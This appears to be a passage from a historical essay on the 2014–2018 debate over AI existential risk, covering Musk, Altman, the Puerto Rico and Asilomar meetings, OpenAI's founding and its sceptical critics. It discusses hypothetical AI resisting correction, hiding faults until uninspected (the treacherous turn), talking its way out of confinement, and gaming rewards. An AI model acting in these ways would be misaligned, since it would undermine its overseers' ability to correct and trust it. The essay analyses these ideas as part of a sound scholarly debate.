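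Gates was milder still. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reports that a Reddit user asked him how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he agreed with Musk and some others and did not understand why some people were not concerned, but he did not repeat the phrase or mention extinction. The headline of BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* is stronger than anything he wrote. In the same Reddit session, he looked forward to robots that would pick fruit and move hospital patients, and said he would probably have become an AI researcher if Microsoft had not worked out. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reports that he had said in an interview the week before that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

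The BBC contrasted Gates's view with that of Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research lab. Horvitz had said of the fear of losing control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

Wozniak sounded the most certain. Entis (2015), in *The Future of AI Is ‘Scary and Very Bad for People’*, quotes him as saying that computers would take over from humans, "no question". He had long dismissed Kurzweil's forecasts but now thought they were coming true. He described something closer to Moravec's economic competition than to extinction, and he did not know whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as ants that get stepped on. In a longer passage from the interview, which the blog Afflictor reprints, he qualified this prediction, saying that the likely end of Moore's law could prevent the bad outcome.

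These speakers had not reached their views independently. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, Gates cited Musk, and Wozniak cited both Hawking and Musk. Hawking and Musk sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute. None of the four pointed to a new result about how machines behave, so their agreement adds little to the evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. But they reached far more people than Bostrom or Yudkowsky could have alone.

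### Altman's case for regulation

Altman made a much longer argument in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that an engineered virus was a more certain threat than a superhuman machine but was unlikely to kill everyone. The machine might be indifferent to people rather than evil, and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Omohundro and Bostrom had made the same argument, and Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He added that as a student in Stanford's AI lab he had learned that programs often reach the goal set for them in ways nobody predicted.

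He was much less sure about the date. He conceded that researchers had made little progress in forty years on what seemed hardest, such as learning and creativity. But he thought human intelligence might come from a few algorithms running on a great deal of computing power, in which case people might be "one algorithm away". He therefore found it hard to have a strong opinion about whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years off.

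Altman criticised people who agreed that superintelligence would be very dangerous but were sure that it was far off or would never come, calling this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". The criticism is fair when people are certain about the timing, but less fair when they have good reasons to expect a long delay and would rather work on nearer problems. Altman himself wrote in his second post that superhuman AI was probably still decades away.

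That post asked the American government, and every other government, to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Altman wanted:

- A new agency to look for groups that were training such a machine or already using one, and to have companies show it periodically what their systems could do.
- Safeguards beyond a certain level of ability, such as computers with no network connection, human intervention in every round of self-improvement, and outside reviews of the software.
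- Operating rules for the first superhuman machine, which would do no harm to humanity, detect any others under development, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
- Plenty of money for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.

He admitted that nobody knew how to give a machine such rules. He was not optimistic that the safeguards would prevent anything but accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. He referred readers to the AI-box experiments, in which Yudkowsky, playing the AI, had talked his way out of confinement.

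Altman also answered the old objection that regulation would only let another country get there first. He thought American companies were far enough ahead to keep their lead despite a little regulation. That argument is a reasonable defence of light rules while the lead is large, but strict rules would be much harder to defend in a close race.

He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He did not explain how a regulator would tell them apart. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later joined OpenAI and then co-founded a rival company, Anthropic.

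### The Puerto Rico conference

From 2 to 5 January 2015, two months before Altman's posts, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people who had worried about their work for years, at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute, Jaan Tallinn and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk provided the money and organisational support, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The scientific committee of eleven included DeepMind's three founders, the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009.

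Yudkowsky and Bostrom took part, as did Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, two members of that panel. Dietterich was by then AAAI's president. Musk, Vinge, Hanson and Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had joined Google with Hinton, also came. The organisers admitted no reporters and barred everyone from sharing another participant's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly.

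The organisers separated two subjects that public debate usually combined. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious spoke about whether and when anyone would create human-level AI. The organisers left the questions of whether machines would have goals and what they would do for a session at four o'clock that afternoon, called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky were among the panelists.

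Other sessions dealt with jobs and the law. The organisers pointed out that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* reports that he later described the conference as a turning point, after which academics began to take the risks seriously. Soares had a stake in that conclusion, but a participant with less of a stake had said something similar in San Juan.

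### What had changed since 2009

That participant was Bart Selman, whose slides in *Intelligence Explosion* compare the mood of 2015 with that of the panel he had chaired with Horvitz. In 2009 the general view was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. By 2015, Selman saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

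Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had built programs that could plan, search and reason, but most had to be given a description of their surroundings. Selman wrote that even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once a machine could recognise objects and speech, its makers could combine that ability with decades of existing work on reasoning and planning, which Selman expected to be a "game changer".

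He gave several causes for the advance:

- The central ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as support for Moravec's view that hardware is the main obstacle.
- Large numbers of people on the internet had supplied data that helped machines learn how humans divide up the world.
- Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale the field had never seen, and large engineering teams had built systems such as IBM's Watson.

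Selman noted that many researchers had abandoned neural networks and had not predicted their success. This counts against the confidence of the 2009 panel, which had judged an intelligence explosion unlikely partly because no existing project seemed to lead to one. It also counts against confident forecasts of rapid progress, which rely on the same imperfect understanding of what will work.

He also listed the remaining limits of machines, such as their lack of common sense. He illustrated this with a sentence from Oren Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that "it" means the table.

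Selman gave no figures, and "a good fraction" could mean a quarter of the field or most of it, but few people were better placed to compare the two periods. The change he described was mainly about when human-level AI might arrive. His reasons all concern that timing, and none of them shows that such a machine would be hard to control.

He reported no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments or ban some of them, but he thought it would be much harder to restrict a technology such as face recognition, which already existed and had many uses. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones. In July of that year, thousands of them signed an open letter calling for a ban on such weapons. For AI in general, he preferred research on safeguards, such as mathematical proof that a system will stay within certain limits, or a separate program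 that monitors it while it runs.

### The letter and the headlines

About a week after the conference, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities. According to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the letter and its attached document reflected many of the views participants discussed in San Juan.

The letter is four paragraphs long, and most of it would not have alarmed anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* opens with the field's twenty years of progress in building systems that perceive and act, then says that the potential benefits are huge and might include the end of disease and poverty. On the risks, the text in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* mentions only "potential pitfalls". It cites the AAAI panel as an earlier effort of the same kind. The signatories recommend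 more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and say that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and does not ask anyone to stop or slow their work.

Much of the press made the letter sound more dramatic than it was. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* carried a report that the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control, but the letter contains no such pledge. CIO's headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, was much more accurate.

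The alarmed reporters did have some basis for their version in the attached document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted with comments from Horvitz, Hassabis, Dietterich and others. Its short-term section covers jobs, law and the reliability of software. Its long-term section considers machines that might escape control, and it quotes Horvitz's plan for a hundred-year study on the possible rise of a dangerous superintelligence. It divides the technical work into four parts:

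1. *Verification* asks whether a system meets its specification. A cleaning robot might fail because of a programming error.
2. *Validity* asks whether the specification was the right one. A robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up could meet its specification by dumping the dirt out and collecting it again.
3. *Security* asks whether outsiders could tamper with the system.
4. *Control* asks whether people can still correct a system after they have built it wrongly.

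The fourth part includes Omohundro's problem, because a machine that plans ahead may have reason to avoid correction. The other three parts also matter for ordinary software, so a researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could support most of the programme.

Tegmark meant the letter to be this broad, and circulated it to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence an existential risk and people such as Etzioni, who thought that one-sided media coverage was giving AI a bad name. Etzioni signed, as did Hawking, Musk, Russell, Norvig and DeepMind's founders. The letter had about 150 signatures at first, nearly 7,000 by the time AAAI's magazine printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and eventually more than 8,000, according to the Future of Life Institute. The total shows that research on controlling AI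 had become respectable, but not how many researchers feared superintelligence, since people on both sides of the argument could sign in good conscience.

Research on keeping AI beneficial had also become easier to fund. In its January newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (2015) announced that Musk had given it $10 million for a worldwide research programme. This was a hundred times the sum Peter Thiel had offered in matching donations to the Singularity Institute a decade earlier. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals on 22 January and in July chose 37 projects from about 300 applications. It awarded them around $7 million, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom, and much of the rest went to computer scientists at universities.

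### From warning to building: OpenAI

By the end of 2015 Musk was also helping to fund OpenAI, a laboratory set up to build advanced AI. Altman had explained the reasoning to him in an email on 25 May that year, which later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if someone was going to do it anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. In June he sent a fuller plan that made safety a leading requirement, and Musk agreed with it.

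Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 1999, when he wanted a superintelligence to arrive before the weapons he feared. The argument is sound only if it matters a great deal who builds the superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control it, well-meaning builders may do as badly as careless ones, and a new competitor gives everyone else another reason to hurry. Altman and Musk could answer that a laboratory without shareholders would have more freedom to slow down and study the problem. In 2015 it was hard to know whether the laboratory would use that freedom once it was in a race.

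Musk has usually traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and then a close friend. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it an "oft-told story", and he told it again under oath in April 2026. According to his testimony, quoted in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and then called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and answered "an open-source nonprofit".

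Part of this has independent support. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes hearing the two men argue at a party in Napa Valley, California, and says that Page used the word. But he portrays Page as an optimist who thinks digital life is the natural next stage of evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. That view is quite different from being content with human extinction, a claim for which Musk is the main source. Tegmark was on good terms with Musk, whose gift had paid for the grants made by Tegmark's institute, but he published the account years before the lawsuit.

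The date is also uncertain. Metz and colleagues place such a quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places one at his party in 2013. The two men may well have argued more than once. If the decisive quarrel was in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the laboratory, so the quarrel can hardly have been the only reason for it.

Musk also worried about Google for more ordinary reasons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. Evidence submitted before the trial showed that he and Altman had agreed that year to build AI more safely and responsibly than the profit-driven companies run by Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reports that Musk told the court he had also met President Obama,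 and that he became more intent on the problem after neither Obama nor Google dealt with it.

OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director. Its backers pledged $1 billion. The founders said they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole and expected to publish most of their work. Musk argued at the time that the best defence against the misuse of AI was for as many people as possible to have it.

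This addressed only one of the dangers that he and Altman had described. Wide access spreads power, which helps if the danger is that one company or government will dominate everyone else, but it also lets more people build a machine that nobody can control. Wide access would also have made Altman's proposed regulation harder, since an agency can watch a few large laboratories much more easily than thousands of people with the same software.

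### What the lawsuit left undecided

Musk sued in 2024, by which time OpenAI had a large for-profit arm. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its original mission. The trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, produced much testimony about 2015, most of it from people with a lot at stake.

Musk and OpenAI's lawyers disagreed about the importance of the nonprofit structure. According to Quartz (2026), Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company but chose not to, and that he would have accepted a minor profit-making arm if it did not come to dominate the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. PBS reports that they questioned Musk about emails he wrote before the founding on whether an ordinary company would be better. Those emails weaken the claim that a nonprofit was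 essential to him from the start, though he could have changed his mind by December.

His motives were also in dispute. Musk told the jury that humanity could survive AI only if nobody who hoped to profit from it controlled it. Axios reports that he later acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023, was a for-profit. OpenAI argued that he was suing to hold back a competitor. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had tried to seize control of the laboratory. Wanting to own AI would not make Musk's fear insincere, and he had been voicing it in public for more than a year before OpenAI existed.

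The two sides also disagreed about whether Musk had kept his financial promises. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million over the first years. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes heated exchanges in which OpenAI's lawyer suggested he had backed away from a larger commitment.

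On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal, and Bloomberg Law described the core claims as untested. The 2015 emails are therefore better evidence of the founders' motives than the testimony or the verdict, because the founders wrote them before they fell out.

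### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed the Puerto Rico conference with one at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. All three founders of the Cambridge centre gave talks or sat on panels, according to CSER (2017). Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence with Kurzweil, Bostrom, Chalmers, Russell, Hassabis, Selman, Tallinn and the writer Sam Harris.

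The participants produced a list of 23 principles. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants who considered it agreed. Eighteen of the principles concern research and ethics, including privacy, the sharing of benefits and the avoidance of an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five deal with the longer term:

- Since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
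- Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- People must plan for the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact.
- Developers must apply strict safety and control measures to systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves.
- People should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity, not one state or organisation.

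This is much more explicit than the 2015 letter, which mentioned neither existential risk nor superintelligence. But the principles don't commit anyone to a view of how likely the danger is. Expected impact is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a researcher who puts the probability near zero can accept the third of these principles and do very little about it. Under the first, enthusiasts should not assume that AI has no limits, and sceptics should not assume that it will stop short of human ability.

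Hawking and Musk signed, as did well over a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including Hassabis and Sutskever, who were then leading research at laboratories that hoped to build AGI. One of the earlier principles is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety in a race, but the signers set up no body to check whether teams complied.

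## How the press and sceptical scientists responded, 2014 to 2018

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 irritated many working AI researchers. They complained that newspapers illustrated the subject with killer robots from films, and that the people reporters quoted most, such as Hawking and Musk, had never built an AI system. Some also answered the argument itself, with objections that vary widely in quality.

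### Film robots and famous names

Skilful publicity explains part of Hawking's prominence. Max Tegmark put together the article of April 2014 and recruited Hawking, Wilczek and Russell as co-authors, according to *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, a shortened Washington Post article in The Week. The four wrote that AI was potentially "the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". CNBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking", left out the hopeful half of the sentence and did not name the other three. The Post's reporter thought the alarm owed as much to media relations as to technological change.

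The reporter found little alarm at MIT's AI laboratory, down the street from Tegmark's office. Its director, Daniela Rus, said that the singularity "rarely comes up" and that self-driving cars still struggled with rain and snow. Boris Katz, another MIT researcher, worried instead about "superstupid" machines, which people allow to act on rules that nobody has fully thought through. Such a machine might do the wrong thing, he said, "but not because it wants to kill you", which is also true of the machine in Bostrom's paperclip example.

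Film imagery made this overlap hard to see. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how people who know AI from films picture its researchers as mad scientists with a robot army, while people who spend their days testing image software picture Bostrom and Hawking as naive technophobes. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also blamed popular culture for polarising opinion. One of them also criticised the books by Bostrom and Tegmark, saying their "wonderful stories" make superintelligence easy to talk about but do not show that it is the greatest risk.

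Articles in 2015 often set Musk, Hawking and Gates against AI researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, as if all the experts were sceptical. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that May with a list of established researchers who took the danger seriously. It included Russell, Legg, McAllester, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The list shows that some experts were worried, but not how common the worry was, because Alexander chose the researchers for their opinions.

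Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further and called most AI researchers the "wrong experts". He argued that knowing how to build AI doesn't mean knowing how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. He has a point, but if neither physicists nor AI researchers count, the only experts left are people who study AI safety, and most of them chose that work because they already thought the danger was real.

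### Thirty years of the New York Times

Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and Ethan Fast of Stanford tried to measure what the public had been reading about AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), they searched more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, then used a fixed list to mark any hopes or fears it expressed. The list included losing control of powerful AI, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with film plots.

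AI's share of the newspaper's coverage rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Worry about jobs and hope for better health care also increased.

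The results only partly support the complaint about films. "Doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely tied to AI between 2010 and 2015, but the link between AI and science fiction had peaked in the early 1990s.

Fast and Horvitz based their figure for loss of control on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because mentions were so rare, they accepted a label if just one of the three workers had chosen it. They tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that about four in five labels were right. Requiring two workers to agree removed all the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. They did not report the same test for loss of control.

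Fast and Horvitz illustrate the growing fear with the opening paragraph of John Markoff's 2009 front-page story about a panel that Horvitz had chaired. Under their rules, the paragraph correctly counts as a sign of growing fear, but that label can mislead because most of the panel doubted that people would lose control of machines.

Fast and Horvitz checked their result by training a program on the newspaper labels and running it on five years of posts from the discussion site Reddit, where it found a similar rise. This is some evidence that the trend was not limited to one newspaper, though the program will also have learned the workers' mistakes. Neither the newspaper articles nor the Reddit posts show what most people believed.

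Research on AI news has grown since, although Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, still call the study of public discussion about AI relatively small. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises two studies. One found that five large American newspapers covered AI mainly in terms of business and technology from 2009 to 2018, and the other found an increasingly critical tone. A study of six British outlets, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), found that industry led the news debate, ahead of academics and politicians. So the typical AI story of these years was probably about a company and its products, and the apocalyptic headlines were conspicuous but a minority.

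Coverage changed more after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, examined 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the launch. They found that media attention rose tenfold and that writers linked AI more closely with danger.

### Two discussions on Edge

Many of the best-known sceptics replied on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers. In November 2014 Jaron Lanier, who had answered Joy in a manifesto in 2000, visited the site's editor, John Brockman, and talked for an hour. He had been thinking about news reports on Musk and Hawking. Brockman published the talk as "The Myth of AI" and invited comments. Eighteen people responded, including Pinker, Brooks, Kevin Kelly and Russell.

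MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) complained that some participants had misunderstood the usual case for concern and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published four months earlier.

Brockman then made the subject Edge's annual question for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?" MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes the prompt, which mentioned Bostrom, Rees and Hawking. According to Gizmodo, Brockman also asked whether thinking machines would expect civil rights and what kind of government they would choose for people. Edge lists 192 contributors. One of them, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, began *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) by pointing out that he was himself a machine that thinks. Because the prompt raised so many questions, contributors could write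 about consciousness or the economy without addressing the control problem. The collection is a useful source of arguments but a poor guide to how many scientists held each one, since Brockman decided whom to ask.

### "Overpopulation on Mars"

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their most popular line when he said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be crowded, he argued, but nobody had landed there yet, so nobody knew enough to do anything useful about the problem. Oren Etzioni, who in 2016 polled leading AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, also thought it was too far off to justify alarm.

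The first report of Horvitz's hundred-year study, published in September 2016, had a similar message. A panel of seventeen led by Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, and wrote mainly about transport, health care, education, policing and jobs. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind", and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with lasting goals of their own. It also opposed regulating AI as a whole, arguing that AI has no clear definition and that its risks differ from one use to another.

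The panel's finding covered only an "imminent" threat, so someone as worried as Bostrom could have accepted it. But the panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, a much stronger claim that a study of the next fourteen years could not support.

Russell replied to Ng that nobody was moving crowds of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily to build human-level AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. He also pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

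Russell's story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but he picked a case in which the breakthrough came. In his Edge essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) pointed, as he had in 2008, to predicted inventions that never arrived. Szilard also had time to think about safety, because the first reactor came nine years after his idea. Still, if nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, it isn't safe to assume that it is distant, and Yampolskiy adds that the safety work might take even longer than building the machine.

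Alexander thought the two sides disagreed less than they believed. The sceptics he read repeatedly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be foolish, and he agreed with both points. The people who were worried did not expect human-level AI any sooner, and Bostrom's dates were later than the average in a survey of AI researchers. The two sides still disagreed about whether a few people should start work on the control problem right away.

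Ng's argument is strongest on this point, because it is hard to work on a machine that nobody can describe. But in 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published a list of safety problems that researchers could study in ordinary learning programs. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on removing dirt. It is uncertain whether solutions to such problems will work for a superintelligence, but the list undermines the most important claim in the Mars comparison, that there was nothing to do. Ng still had a good case against panic in 2015 and against asking most of the field to change its subject.

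### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker's essay gives the fullest version of the objection that machines would have no reason to dominate anyone. He argues that people who predict disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans produce tyrants because natural selection shaped their brains for rivalry, he argues, but nobody would shape a computer that way. He finds it telling that few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to rule. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, made a similar argument in 2016. He said evolution had built violence and greed for resources into people, and machines would not have them unless someone put them in.

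Bostrom, like Pinker, separates intelligence from goals, a view he calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that a very intelligent machine need not want to harm people, and Bostrom concludes that it need not care about them. Both conclusions follow from the premise, but neither settles whether a machine indifferent to people would be safe. Omohundro had argued that such a machine might resist people simply because they were preventing it from reaching its goal.

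In his comment on Lanier's talk, Russell said the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He described a machine that can adjust *n* variables but whose objective depends on only *k* of them. He argued that the machine will often push the other variables to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly with the objective.

For example, a program that runs a region's power stations might be given the objective of minimising the cost of electricity. Hydroelectric power is cheap, and the objective does not include preserving drinking water, so the cheapest plan may be to drain the reservoirs. The program could do this without any ambition, and a more capable program would find the plan sooner.

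Pinker anticipated this reply. He considered a machine so clever at achieving one goal, such as getting energy, that it tramples on others, such as human safety. He answered that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do for table saws and cars, and would have "plenty of time for feedback" because progress was so slow. His argument then depends on a forecast that progress will stay slow and that faults will appear while people can still fix them, rather than on psychology. Bostrom's treacherous turn was meant to explain why the most dangerous fault might stay hidden. The comparison with table saws doesn't address that possibility, because a saw behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

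Pinker also doubted that anyone would ever have a lasting economic reason to build a machine with all the powers of the human mind. Edge's *HEY, LET'S SPEND $400 BILLION RESEARCHING "THE SINGULARITY"* reprints a blunter remark by the novelist Bruce Sterling, "A Singularity has no business model". This was a poor forecast, since Google had already bought DeepMind when Pinker wrote, and OpenAI's backers made their pledge later that year.

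Pinker and LeCun were right to dismiss the resentful robots of films, but their case against Omohundro and Russell depended on AI progress being slow and mistakes being visible.

### Switching it off

A related objection is that people could choose not to build a dangerous machine, or could turn it off. In a later book, Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was simple: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if a machine was trying to exterminate them, and then turn the computers off.

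Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote both men and distinguish between intervening before a superintelligence exists and intervening afterwards. They doubt that later interventions, including Schmidt's off switch, would work, because a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion would expect the attempt and prepare for it. This seems right for a true superintelligence, but Schmidt's answer is better for a machine only somewhat cleverer than people, which may be the first kind anyone has to deal with.

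Pinker's advice not to build a dangerous machine applies before the machine exists, when people clearly have the power to stop. But it works only if everyone able to build the machine follows it and someone recognises the dangerous design in advance. Moravec had raised the difficulty of getting everyone to comply against Joy in 2000, and Pinker's one-line remedy does not address it.

### Many kinds of intelligence, and no sudden leap

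Rodney Brooks returned to the subject in November 2014 with a blog post called "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years, because people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with progress towards a mind that has intentions.

He explained the confusion in a 2017 essay. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee, listeners assume that the person also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that people can't eat one. A program may label the same photograph correctly without any of this knowledge. People who see the program's performance assume it has the competence a human would need to do the same.

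This is an excellent warning against reading too much into a demonstration. It is much more relevant to how close human-level AI was than to what would happen after someone built it.

Kevin Kelly of Wired made a more radical objection in 2017. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Tooby similarly argued, in his "iron law", that whatever makes a program clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, so nobody will discover a single method for general intelligence.

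Alexander's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) quotes Russell's answer to Kelly. Russell argued that a machine could exceed people on every dimension that matters, making it smarter even by Kelly's standard, but that it would not need to. He noted that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody can say that people are smarter than chimpanzees, but this does little to help the chimpanzees.

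Russell clearly has the better argument here, because a machine that was poor at music but excellent at strategy, programming and persuasion would still be dangerous. Tooby's law is a stronger objection, because it suggests that such a combination would be difficult to build, but evolution produced a fairly general intelligence in humans.

The sceptics' arguments about speed were stronger. In 2017 Brooks criticised stories in which one superintelligence appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He argued that people will have lived with many less clever and less hostile machines, and adapted, before anyone builds a very clever and hostile one. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, attacked forecasts based on acceleration, arguing that faster progress doesn't tell us when we will reach a goal if we don't know how far away it is or what lies in between.

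Hanson had made a more detailed version of Brooks's argument to Yudkowsky in 2008, and in both cases the other side lacked the evidence to settle it. Gradual progress would remove much of the danger, but not if people noticed the early accidents and carried on because their competitors did.

Lanier also offered a thought experiment in which somebody finds a way to print cheap assassination drones. In one version teenagers or terrorists send them out to kill people, and in the other an AI does. Lanier argued that the danger lies in the *actuator*, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. Society would have to control the drones in either case, so he called talk about AI "a massive misdirection".

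He is right about simple drones, and the policy he recommends would be sensible even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. But in his example the controller needs no intelligence. Police can trace teenagers, who may also run out of money or lose interest. A controller that could foresee what the police would do, and find another weapon when they seized the first, would be much harder to stop. Yudkowsky's captive machine talked its way out using only typed words.

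### A distraction from present harms

Lanier cared more about harm that was already happening. He pointed out that automatic translation depends on examples that companies gather every day from millions of human translators without paying them. He argued that presenting the program as a mind hides those people and their claim to a share of the profits.

In the New York Times in June 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called the hand-wringing over superintelligence a distraction from systems that already discriminated, such as software that was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white ones as future criminals. She suggested that wealthy white men might see a superintelligent predator as the greatest threat because the existing harms fell on other people. In October she and the lawyer Ryan Calo wrote in Nature that fears about the future were distracting researchers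 from the risks of systems in use.

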